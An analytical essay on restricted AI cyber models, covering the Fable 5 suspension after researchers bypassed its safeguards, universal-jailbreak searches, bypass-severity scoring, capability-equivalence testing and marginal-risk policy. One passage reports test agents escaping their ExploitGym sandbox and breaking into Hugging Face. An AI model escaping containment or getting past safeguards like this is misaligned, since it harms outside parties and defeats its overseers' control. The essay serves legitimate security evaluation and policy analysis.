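In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages roughly 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach. A developer looking for distillation therefore has to find what thousands of accounts have in common, such as similar requests or shared payment details. Even then, it can't tell how much the imitator's model has learned until someone tests that model.

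Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, later accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on Fable's best outputs, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The timing makes this difficult but not impossible. The public could use Fable 5 for about three days in June and again from 1 July, and government testers already had Kimi K3 that month. But copying can start quickly. Anthropic said in February that MiniMax had switched nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

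The Decoder suggests that distillation would explain why Kimi K3 does well on general tests but is far behind on exploits. Fable 5's classifiers block advanced offensive requests, so its answers would include few examples of exploit development. This explanation is plausible, but the scores are weak evidence for it, because a company that had never used Fable 5 and had spent little effort on exploits would get the same pattern of scores.

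Blocking those answers doesn't keep all the cyber ability out of a copy either. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's hacking ability to general gains in ability, and anyone can buy access to those general abilities in Fable 5. An imitator could copy them and then raise its model's exploit scores with further training, which worked for GLM-5.3. Fable 5's safeguards reroute some requests related to distillation, according to ChatAI's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Restricted Mythos 5 Model* (2026), but a request for ordinary code looks the same whether or not the customer plans to train on the answer.

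### The suspension of Fable 5

The best-known jailbreak (a way past a restricted model's safeguards) led to Fable 5 being taken off the market three days after its release. Anthropic had told the government about the planned release several times, and the government had not objected, according to a source close to the company quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

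On the evening of Thursday, 11 June, Amazon gave officials a report by its researchers, who had got Fable 5 to provide cyber help that its safeguards were meant to block. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the concerns with senior officials, and that one source told Politico the government had asked for Amazon's view of the model. At least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning.

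Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. According to an Anthropic source, they called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a "national security threat" without giving details. The export-control directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. It barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone's access to both models by about 10 p.m.

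David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, gave the government's side on X the next day. He wrote that a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had found a way to bypass the guardrails that separate Fable 5 from the cyber abilities of Mythos. According to Sacks, the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Amodei had refused. Sacks said the government had acted reluctantly and wanted Fable 5 back on sale once Anthropic had fixed it. In his view, a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon is almost necessarily serious. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic could have avoided the ban if it had not dismissed the finding as isolated.

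The government may have had another reason. Semafor, a news site, reported that it suspected Chinese involvement, but other outlets have relayed the story differently. Tom's Hardware wrote that the White House suspected a China-linked group of having accessed Mythos, while Nolan writes that officials suspected such a group of using the bypass that Amazon had found. Access to Mythos would be worse, because the group might have had the model with few safeguards, whereas using the bypass would have given it only what that method unlocked. Semafor could not say what evidence the government had. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised Chinese access to Mythos in their talks about the bypass, and that Anthropic blocks its products in China, but neither point rules out unauthorized access.

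Anthropic first replied on the day of the ban, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said that the flaws identified in the demonstration it had seen were few, minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. Before the release, Anthropic, the US government, AISI and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards, and none had found a universal bypass, one that unlocks a wide range of cyber abilities. Anthropic argued that if a narrow bypass were enough to recall a model, every leading developer would have to stop releasing new ones.

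Anthropic's technical staff travelled to Washington that weekend. On 26 June, the government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that the talks had brought "significant progress", according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Fable 5 came back with a new classifier that, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also stops more harmless coding and debugging requests than before. As Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* points out, Fable 5 can still find the flaws in the report. When the classifier recognises the reported technique, it sends the request to Opus 4.8, but it does nothing about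 techniques that nobody has reported. Anthropic's tests found that Opus 4.8 could identify the same flaws, so the change may make little difference to an attacker looking for those flaws.

### What Anthropic's comparison proves

By 30 June, Anthropic had tested whether other models could do what Fable 5 did in Amazon's report. It found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code showing how to exploit one of the flaws, which Anthropic's first statement had not mentioned. All eight models that Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest and cheapest model.

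If the comparison is sound, the outputs in the report gave attackers nothing new. Katie Moussouris, an outside expert who heads the security company Luta Security, read the report and did not find it alarming either. She told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with the research, and that the researchers had obtained help that defenders need every AI model to provide.

But the comparison covers only the outputs that Amazon's researchers chose to show, and they may have stopped once they had enough to prove their point. To learn how much the bypass unlocks, a tester would have to use it on tasks that Mythos 5 can do and Opus 4.8 can't, such as difficult exploits. If Fable 5 with the bypass did no better than Opus 4.8, its safeguards would still be blocking the abilities that matter. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but it has published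 no test of this kind. A comparison based on one bypass also can't show what another bypass would unlock.

Some people have also read too much into the comparison in the other direction. Tom's Hardware says it supports the argument that Mythos-class cyber abilities were oversold. But if the safeguards limited Amazon's researchers to easy tasks, other models would match those results no matter how strong the underlying model was. The comparison is evidence about the bypass and doesn't affect Mythos 5's lead on ExploitBench, which testers measure with the safeguards off.

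Anthropic ran the comparison while it was trying to get its product back on sale. It therefore benefited from Fable 5's outputs looking ordinary, whereas in April it had benefited from Mythos Preview looking unique. Its account doesn't say how many attempts each model had or how much the testers told each model about where to look, both of which determined the results of many earlier reproduction tests. The government and Amazon helped to review the report, but Anthropic describes the testing as its own.

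CAISI's researchers tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the change and, in Anthropic's words, agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". This is some evidence that serious bypasses are hard to find, although it comes from Anthropic's summary. The tests were not an independent check on whether GPT-5.5 or Kimi K2.7 can find the flaws in Amazon's report.

Much of the dispute arose because the two sides were judging different things. An administration official told Axios that other models did not pose the same threat because they did not exceed Mythos's level. That is a reason to worry about any bypass of Fable 5's safeguards, since someone might extend it. Anthropic judged the bypass by the output it had actually produced.

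The government's position is partly reasonable. Amazon reported its bypass only two days after the release, despite all the testing beforehand, so officials could reasonably expect more to follow. But they have published no evidence that this bypass, or any other, gave access to what makes Mythos 5 dangerous.

### How far a bypass can take an attacker

Anthropic deliberately makes Fable 5's classifiers block many requests that are probably harmless, which it calls the safety margin. It calls a bypass minor if it only gets one of these requests through. A narrow harmful bypass unlocks one dangerous behaviour, and a universal bypass unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic classed all the Fable 5 bypasses reported by 30 June as minor. A simple count of bypasses is misleading because the more harmless requests a model blocks, the more ways there are to bypass its classifiers without doing any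 harm.

A narrow bypass is least useful for long attacks, where Mythos is furthest ahead of other models, according to the essay *Fable 5-safe-v2-final-final*. An attack on The Last Ones, for example, takes 32 steps. If a bypass gets each step past the classifiers 90% of the time, and the steps are independent, the chance that all 32 get through is 0.9³², or about 3%. At 99% per step, it is about 72%.

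An attacker can retry a blocked step or give it to an open-weight model. Retries leave more traces, and Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days partly to investigate bypasses. An open-weight model helps only if the blocked steps don't need Mythos-level ability. A universal bypass would be much more dangerous because it would tend to work at every step.

FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI security, searched four public models in July for universal bypasses, which it defined as attacks that worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as cyber security. For each model, its researchers combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,000 random attacks and 500 expert-guided ones, according to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026). They found 448 universal attacks on xAI's Grok 4.5 and 249 on Google's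 Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none on Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that finding a working attack on Grok 4.5 cost about $58, compared with $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In cyber security alone, the cost for Grok 4.5 was $24. FAR.AI puts the cost for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol above $14,200.

This is better evidence than Anthropic's own assurances, but it doesn't show that Fable 5 has no universal bypass. If 0.3% of attacks of this kind worked, 1,000 chosen at random would still all fail about 5% of the time. FAR.AI also relied on techniques that were already public. A state or a successful criminal gang could afford far more than $14,200 and might develop new techniques.

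FAR.AI warns that attackers can turn to another model when one refuses them. That is true for requests that both models could fulfil, but bypassing Grok 4.5's safeguards does not give it capabilities it lacks.

Besides monitoring its users, Anthropic relies on outsiders to report bypasses. It opened a reporting programme for Fable 5 after the suspension. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* notes that anyone can submit a finding without signing a confidentiality agreement, and that researchers may tell other affected developers. But the programme pays nothing, and someone who plans to use a bypass in an attack has a strong reason to keep it secret.

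### Scoring a bypass by what it adds

The suspension showed that there was no agreed way to judge how serious a bypass is. Anthropic and the government acknowledged this in their talks, according to a Politico report cited in the Ukrainian news article *Уряд США та Anthropic розробляють єдині стандарти безпеки АІ* (Компьютерное Обозрение). Anthropic proposed a four-part score on 30 June, and in July it published a fuller draft that it had worked on with its Glasswing partners.

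The most important part is capability gain, which measures how much a bypass adds to what attackers can already do with existing tools, including other public models. If it adds nothing, the scoring stops and the bypass gets level 0. Otherwise, the assessor adds up the scores for all four parts to reach a level from 0 to 4, with each level several times more serious than the one below. Assessors can raise the final level if they think the calculation understates the danger, but they can't lower it.

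Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw that became public in December 2021 and affected widely used software. If someone had used a bypass that month to get a model to find the flaw, and no other tool could have found it, the capability gain would have been large. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so a bypass with the same result would score zero.

By this measure, the outputs in Amazon's report would also score zero if Anthropic's comparison is right. The draft therefore supports Anthropic's side of the dispute that led to it. Comparing a bypass with existing tools is still sensible, because assessments of marginal risk use the same reasoning. By the same comparison, every cyber bypass of Fable 5 would score zero for capability gain if an unrestricted equal of Mythos 5 were widely available.

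The stopping rule could lead assessors to miss a universal bypass, though. A researcher may demonstrate a bypass on an easy task out of caution or because the task is quick to check. If assessors score only that demonstration, they will put the capability gain at zero and stop without asking how many other tasks the bypass unlocks. They could avoid this mistake by trying the bypass on harder tasks before scoring it.

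In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published version 1.0 of a similar score. The Forum grades each part from 0 to 3 and also measures capability gain against the tools that exist at the time. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy* calls the two proposals strikingly similar but has no confirmation that Anthropic helped write the new one.

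| Part of the score | Anthropic's July draft | The Forum's version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Zero ends the scoring; the top score is for expert-level output with severe consequences if misused | 0: no better than existing tools; 3: similar to a model without safeguards |
| Breadth | Zero if the bypass works on only one vulnerability | 0: one action or target; 3: at least two unrelated kinds of attack |
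| Ease of turning it into an attack | Higher if the model does more of the work and the user needs less skill with language models | 0: an expert has to steer it; 3: a novice can automate an attack with little effort |
| Ease of obtaining the technique | Zero if it takes months of specialist work or a trusted reporter keeps it secret; top score if it is public | 0: needs great expense, privileged access or special equipment; 3: anyone can look it up |

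The two ends of the Forum's scale for capability gain use different baselines. A zero compares the bypassed model with other tools, while a three compares it with the same model without safeguards. A complete bypass of a weak model could fit both scores, since the attacker would get everything the model can do but nothing better than a free alternative. The Forum presumably intends a zero in that case, because it treats a bypass that adds nothing to existing tools as outside the purpose of the score. It is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the score before then.

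## What evidence would settle the question

The new scores for bypasses compare each bypass with the tools attackers already have, so they only work if assessors know what those tools can do. One sound demonstration can prove that an unrestricted equal exists, but no number of failed searches can prove that none does, because the tester may have picked the wrong model, looked in the wrong place or given up too soon.

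*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) makes the same point about testing a single model. A test can show that a model has at least a certain level of ability but not that it has no more, because there is no principled way to tell whether the tester has drawn out its full ability. The token budget alone can change the result. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, Lyptus Research found that GPT-5.3-Codex succeeds half the time on cyber tasks that take human experts 3.1 hours when its budget is two million tokens, and on tasks that take them 10.5 hours when its budget is ten million.

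A model can also fail a test for reasons that have little to do with the ability being tested. In April, Mythos Preview failed an AISI cyber range that simulates an industrial control system. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* explains that the model got stuck in the ordinary office network and never reached the industrial equipment, so the test did not measure its skill with that equipment. By May, the stronger version that Anthropic gave its partners had completed the range in three of ten attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

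A model's failure is still some evidence that it isn't an equal, especially when it falls far short. *Safety Cases* (2024), which sets out ways to argue that an AI system is safe, accepts inability as an argument if the developer can show a large margin of safety, because better tools may later add to what the model can do. A model that can't trigger a known flaw is therefore much less likely to be an equal than one that fails at the last step of an exploit. Barnett and Thiergart add that for misuse, only the abilities that people can bring out of a model matter, so tests that match the effort of a well-funded attacker come close to settling the question.

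### A decisive test of an available model

If the possible equal is a public or open-weight model, a tester with access to the restricted model can run both on the same tasks. Government institutes are better placed to do this than the companies that ran reproduction tests without access to Mythos Preview. For example, when UK AISI and CAISI assessed Kimi K3, they tested closed US models with their safeguards disabled.

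The tasks have to be new to both models. Cheng and colleagues explain that Anthropic tested attacks on smart contracts (programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency) using only 12 exploits, all reported after the training data of every tested model ended. Software maintainers could supply more tasks by sharing with testers flaws they know about but have not yet published. Testers can run an open-weight model on their own machines, but requests to a closed model usually pass through the developer's servers, so the developer would have to agree not to keep them or train on them.

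To test whether a model can discover flaws, testers should give it whole codebases without saying where to look. *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, by Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini, describes a small test of this kind by their security company, Hacktron. Hacktron gave eight models the code of Fider, a web application for collecting user feedback, cut off internet access, and counted how many of 15 flaws each model found. Fider's maintainers had patched all 15 after the models' stated training cutoffs. GPT-5.5 found 11, the open-weight DeepSeek V4 found eight and GLM-5.2 found seven. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash both found a critical flaw that let an attacker take over an account without logging in, but no open-weight model did. Because Fider is a small application and Hacktron did not test Mythos, the result can't show whether Mythos has an equal. A larger test could use the same design.

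The software around the model made a large difference here too. GPT-5.5 found 11 flaws with Hacktron's software but only seven with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Hacktron sells the software and so has an interest in the result, but the difference is large enough that a tester should run both models in the same software, to isolate the difference between the models, and also run each in the best software available for it, which comes closer to what attackers would have. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report by the US defence contractor Booz Allen, likewise treats the model, its software, its tools and its degree of autonomy as one unit of risk. If human experts are part of the system, the tester also has to count their hours.

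Both models must be tested with their safeguards off. Opus 4.8 found only six of Fider's flaws, while the older Sonnet 4.6 found 11. Pedhapati and colleagues suspect that guardrails interfered, or that extra reasoning led Opus 4.8 to dismiss real findings. With the safeguards on, nobody can tell which explanation is correct.

Equal budgets can mean equal tokens or equal money, and the tester should try both. At the prices AISI gives, one run of Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones costs as much as about 70 runs of DeepSeek V4-Pro. Each model also needs strong elicitation. For an open-weight model, that includes the further training a determined attacker would give it.

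Some of the code should contain no flaw, to expose false alarms. The Decoder describes a sample in which a user's input seems to reach a database unchecked, but the program discards the input first. Of 13 Anthropic models, only Opus 4.6 clearly identified the code as safe.

The tasks also have to be hard enough for the restricted model to fail some of them. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 scored close to 100% on the longest tasks in one of AISI's test suites. When scores are this high, the better model may have abilities that the tasks don't require. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024), a theoretical model of capability testing, recommends dividing effort between tests near the best current estimate of what models can do and tests of more severe abilities.

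Testers should decide what counts as success before they see any results. On ExploitGym, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks by exploiting the intended flaw, and Opus 4.6 on 15. If attacks through any other flaw also count, the totals are 226 and 36, and the ratio between the two models falls from about ten to about six. An attacker can use any flaw that works, so the broader count better reflects the threat, but a researcher measuring skill at exploiting a given flaw needs the narrower one. Automatic scoring removes some other disputes. For example, ExploitBench replays each advanced attack with the computer's memory arranged differently, so a model can't pass by reusing an address that worked once.

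The tester should also be independent of both developers. Moonshot said in October that its new Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on the company's own cyber test, while a similar version without its risk-reduction measures scored 90.5%. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* notes that nobody had independently verified these scores. A private test also can't be used to compare the model with another company's. For ExploitBench, Anthropic ran its own models and gave the transcripts to the benchmark's creators, who verified the results. This guards against misreported scores, but a developer could still put more effort into getting a high score from its own model than others put into theirs.

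### How close counts as equal

Even a perfect test can't show that two models are exactly equal. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) cites an argument by Mahran that a judge can certify that two perceptions differ, but not that they are the same. Similarly, two models that agree on every task so far may differ on the next one. A tester therefore has to set an equivalence margin beforehand, which is the smallest difference that would matter, and then show that the real difference is smaller.

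*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) examined 16 claims that a compressed model, a copy altered to need less memory, performs as well as the original. None of the claims used a numerical margin set in advance. The paper recommends two one-sided tests, one to rule out that the copy is worse by more than the margin and the other to rule out that it is better by more than the margin. For an unrestricted equal, only the first test is needed, because a model that beats the restricted one is at least as useful to an attacker.

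Two models are not necessarily equal just because a test found no statistically significant difference between them. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten runs, while one of the leading closed models completed it in six of ten. By Fisher's exact test, chance alone would divide the seven successes at least this unevenly about 6% of the time (a two-sided p-value of about 0.06). That is just above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the difference is not significant, even though the closed model succeeded six times as often.

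The test was too small to establish much. The 95% interval for the true success rate runs from 0.3% to 45% for Kimi K3 and from 26% to 88% for the closed model. Comparing Kimi K3 with the other leading model, which succeeded seven times, gives a p-value of about 0.02, so a single extra success is enough to make the difference statistically significant.

Kimi K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of ExploitBench's 41 flaws, which is stronger evidence than ten runs with mixed results. If its true success rate were p, the chance of 41 failures in a row would be (1 − p)⁴¹. That chance is 5% when p is about 7%, so the one-sided 95% upper bound on its success rate is about 7%. The most capable models succeeded on about 49% of the flaws, so bad luck can't explain the gap.

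However, the bound applies to other targets only if the 41 flaws, all of which are in V8, are a fair sample of what an attacker would face. It also holds only if attackers use no more elicitation than the institutes did. Even a rate below 7% can be dangerous, since an attacker who succeeds 5% of the time and tries 41 flaws can expect about two working exploits.

Showing that a model is no worse than another by more than a small margin takes many more tasks. Adapting Singh's formula to this one-sided question gives

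n = d × (2.49 / m)²

where n is the number of tasks, m is the margin as a fraction, and d is the share of tasks that exactly one of the two models solves. With that many tasks, a true equal has an 80% chance of passing, and a model that trails by the full margin has a 5% chance. (Singh also uses 2.49 for the two-sided test, but an 80% chance of passing there requires about 2.93.)

Suppose, for illustration, that one model succeeds and the other fails on 20% of the tasks. A test with a margin of 10 percentage points would then need 124 tasks, and one with a margin of 5 points would need about 500. With ExploitBench's 41 tasks, the margin could be no smaller than about 17 points. Repeating the same tasks reduces the effect of luck on each one, but it doesn't show how the models would do on other flaws.

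The right margin depends on how often the restricted model succeeds. If it succeeds half the time, a model within 10 points of it is still a serious threat. Mythos Preview produced complete exploits in about 14% of its attempts in Anthropic's comparison, so with a 10-point margin, a model that succeeded only 4% of the time would count as its equal.

In that comparison, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a gap of 1.5 percentage points. If the attempts were independent, the one-sided 95% bound would put GLM-5.3 at most 5.3 points behind. It could therefore be level with Mythos Preview, or it could produce only about three exploits for every five that Mythos Preview produces. The bound is rough because the attempts cover the same flaws repeatedly and so are not fully independent.

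A tester could call the two models equivalent on this measure if they had set a margin of 6 points beforehand, but not if they had set 3. Choosing 6 points after seeing the result would only show that larger differences are unlikely. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), a study of AI models used to grade other models, calls such limits "exclusion bounds" and does not treat them as proof of equivalence.

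Models with similar totals can also have different abilities. Singh compared two compressed versions of one model on 1,000 mathematics problems and found that their average scores differed by only 0.58 points, although they disagreed about 17.7% of the time. Two cyber models could likewise break into the same number of targets, but not all the same ones. An attacker with both would then reach more targets than with either alone. Testers should therefore record the result of every task. They may have to share some records only with another trusted tester, since a working exploit is dangerous to publish.

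A lag in months cannot replace a direct comparison. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds that GLM-5.3's score on Epoch AI's index matches those of the best closed models six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026), reporting the finding in *The Epoch Brief* on 23 October, write that it matches the top closed models "from 6-7 months ago". Counting back from that date gives late March or April, around the time Mythos Preview was announced, but counting back from GLM-5.3's release in August gives January or February, when the best models were much weaker. The same lag could therefore mean that GLM-5.3 equals Mythos Preview or is well behind it.

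### Weighing evidence that falls short of proof

Most of the evidence about unrestricted equals is weaker than a decisive test. Bayes's rule shows how much a piece of evidence should change someone's mind. It depends on how likely the evidence would be if an equal existed and how likely it would be if none did. If P is the probability of an equal before the evidence, A is the likelihood of the evidence with an equal and B its likelihood without one, the new probability is

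P × A / (P × A + (1 − P) × B)

Suppose someone starts out 30% confident that attackers have an unrestricted equal. The table applies the rule to three pieces of evidence separately. All the numbers are invented.

| Evidence | Likelihood if an equal exists | Likelihood if none exists | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| An available model finds a published flaw after a hint | 0.95 | 0.80 | 34% |
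| An available model succeeds on a whole codebase without hints | 0.70 | 0.05 | 86% |
| Six months pass without visible attacks | 0.70 | 0.95 | 24% |

Passing the hinted test raises the estimate only from 30% to 34%, because much weaker models can pass it too. The calculation is (0.30 × 0.95) / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.80) = 0.285 / 0.845 ≈ 0.34. Ten such tests are not independent evidence, because if a hint makes the flaw easy to see, ten models will find it whether or not any of them is an equal. Treating the tests as independent would put the estimate too high, at about 70%.

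Success without hints is much stronger evidence, provided that the success is real. Suppose the tester learns that the model may have seen the answers in training, and so raises the probability of success if no equal exists from 0.05 to 0.30. The probability that an equal exists then drops from 86% to 50%. The test therefore needs tasks that the model has not seen in training.

Seeing no attacks for six months only slightly lowers the estimated probability that an unrestricted equal exists. For a spy agency that rarely uses its tools, the likelihood of seeing no attacks might be 0.93 if it has an equal and 0.95 if it doesn't, so the probability would stay at about 30%.

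### Evidence about models outsiders can't test

Government testers can sometimes evaluate a model before outsiders can download it, as UK AISI and CAISI did with Kimi K3, although Moonshot's hosting setup limited which tests they could run. An institute could test a private company's model, such as 360's, under a similar agreement and publish whether the model came within the margin without revealing the exploits. A foreign intelligence agency with its own model has no reason to agree to such a test.

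How far secret intelligence can settle the question depends on what an agency obtains. If it had a copy of the model's weights, it could test the model directly. A rival's internal test results would help only if the tasks were similar enough to those used to test the restricted model, and an intercepted boast would be much weaker evidence. Allied governments could check one another's evidence. Officials could make their public conclusions more useful by saying whether they concern finding flaws or exploiting them, and how confident the officials are. Giving these details need not expose a source.

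After an attack, investigators can look for the model's instructions and outputs on the attacker's machines, which would show which steps the model took and where people helped. A copy of the model itself would be better evidence. Traces on the victim's machines rarely show as much. Booz Allen writes that suspected Chinese state actors reportedly used autonomous tools against several government bodies in an Asian country in August. Even if that is right, it doesn't show that the attackers had an equal of Mythos, because an autonomous attack on weak defences doesn't require one.

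Investigators learn far more when the model's owner cooperates. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* recounts how, in July, OpenAI's test agents escaped their ExploitGym environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI knew which model it had been running and could examine it, but the victim of an attack by a foreign state can't expect that kind of help.

Rival laboratories could also test one another's models. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the research organisation GovAI, warns that companies may overestimate a competitor if they rely on its public claims, which may be exaggerated or come from different tests. It cites a joint evaluation by OpenAI and Anthropic as an example of cooperation. To compare unreleased models without handing over their weights, each laboratory could run its own model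 on tasks set by a trusted third party, which would check the results. The third party would still have to watch for a laboratory that deliberately underperformed to hide its lead.

What counts as good evidence therefore depends on what someone means by "exists", and in several cases outsiders can't obtain it.

| What "exists" means | Evidence that would confirm it | Evidence that would count against it | Who can obtain it |
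|---|---|---|---|
| Another developer's public model | It comes within the margin with safeguards off, and attackers can do the same work by bypassing its safeguards | It falls well short despite strong elicitation, or its safeguards withstand long, well-funded attacks | Developers and government institutes; outsiders can test the safeguards |
| An open-weight model | It comes within the margin on unseen codebases and exploit tasks | It falls well short even after weeks of elicitation and further training | Anyone can test it, but a direct comparison needs access to the restricted model |
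| An unannounced company or state model | It passes a test by agreement, or investigators obtain a copy that passes | It fails a cooperative test, or reliable intelligence shows that the holder depends on weaker tools | The holder, testers it admits and intelligence services |
| A stolen copy or hijacked account | Investigators find the weights elsewhere, or records show unauthorised use | Complete records show no unexplained transfers or use, though a skilled intruder may leave none | The developer, its suppliers and customers, and investigators |
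| The restricted model with its safeguards bypassed | The bypass works on hard tasks that weaker models can't do | The bypassed model does no better than weaker models on those tasks, though another bypass might | The developer and government institutes; outsiders can test the public version |
| A weaker model used by experts | The whole team matches the restricted model on unseen targets, at a cost attackers could afford | The team falls well short or needs more expert hours than attackers have | Security companies and institutes with access to the restricted model |

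## Company and legal rules that depend on the answer

Developers rarely have decisive evidence of what their rivals' models can do, but several have written rules that depend on it. Most of these rules are in safety frameworks, which set out the abilities a company considers dangerous and how it will protect a model that has them. Williams and colleagues counted thirteen organisations with such a framework in October 2025. At least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred, explicitly or implicitly, to marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what competitors' models already pose.

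### How marginal risk entered the debate

Marginal risk became a common term in the argument over open-weight models. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues complained that studies of misuse often showed that a model could help with something harmful, but did not ask how much help people could already get from a search engine or existing software. They proposed six steps, which would apply to an open-weight model that writes exploits roughly like this:

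1. Identify the threat. "Criminals use the model to attack browsers that people have not updated" is specific enough to assess, while "cyber risk" is not.
2. Estimate the existing risk without the model. Criminals already buy exploits and copy published ones.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as automatic updates.
4. Look for evidence that the model adds to the risk that remains.
5. Ask how easily defenders could deal with the addition, for instance by patching faster or by using the same model on their own code.
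6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

One of the paper's examples was automated vulnerability discovery, where it found the added risk low, partly because defenders can use the same tools. The paper's steps for assessing risk are still sound, but that finding applies only to the models of early 2024, none of which could do what GLM-5.3 does.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that most current evaluations do not systematically compare models with existing tools and proprietary models. It adds that one comparison on release day is not enough, because users can later train away a model's protections. It therefore recommends that developers specify in advance which events would prompt a new comparison.

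### How the baseline changes the verdict

The main difficulty is choosing what to compare the model against, which is the question in the title of Jide Alaga and Michael Chen's 2025 paper, *Marginal Risk Relative to What?* Suppose a company wants to sell a model with few safeguards and expects criminals to do $20 billion of damage a year if it does. The table shows how much of that damage the release adds under four baselines. All the figures are invented.

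| Baseline | Yearly damage in the baseline | Damage the release adds |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | $8 billion | $12 billion |
| Tools available in 2021 | $9 billion | $11 billion |
| The developer's last model on sale | $14 billion | $6 billion |
| A rival's equal already available | $19 billion | $1 billion |

The victims lose $20 billion in every row, but a company that accepts up to $2 billion of added damage would approve the release only under the last baseline.

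Each baseline suits a different purpose. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses a world without AI. It estimates the risk from attacks such as phishing and ransomware if attackers gained nothing from AI, and then if all of them used it fully. This comparison measures the effect of AI as a whole on cyber security, which no single company controls. A fixed past date gives every later release the same starting point. Comparison with the developer's last model shows whether the new one is more capable. Only comparison with a rival's model shows whether holding back this one would change anything.

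*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) generally favors using marginal risk for dangers that existed before AI, including cyberattacks, but recommends measuring it in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. It also discusses whether the baseline should include systems that competitors are expected to release. If the baseline includes them, each company may behave recklessly because it expects the others to. This matters for cyber models because a developer can nearly always point to an open-weight equal that is probably a few months away.

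### OpenAI's conditions

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) judges models against more than one baseline. OpenAI tracks a dangerous ability only if people could not cause the same harm without frontier AI, using older tools such as those available in 2021. It rates a model's cyber ability High if the model removes existing bottlenecks, for example by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. It rates the ability Critical if, among other things, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. A rival's model can change how much protection OpenAI requires, but not these definitions.

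The relevant clause applies when another developer develops or releases a model with High or Critical ability and without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" this, it may adjust its own requirements in that area of capability, on these conditions:

- OpenAI judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
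- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to back this up.

The last condition is easy to meet when the rival model is open-weight, because anyone can remove that model's safeguards and so almost any protection counts as better. The decision then depends mostly on the first condition, which OpenAI judges itself. The threshold for severe harm is so high that a few billion dollars of extra ransomware damage might not count.

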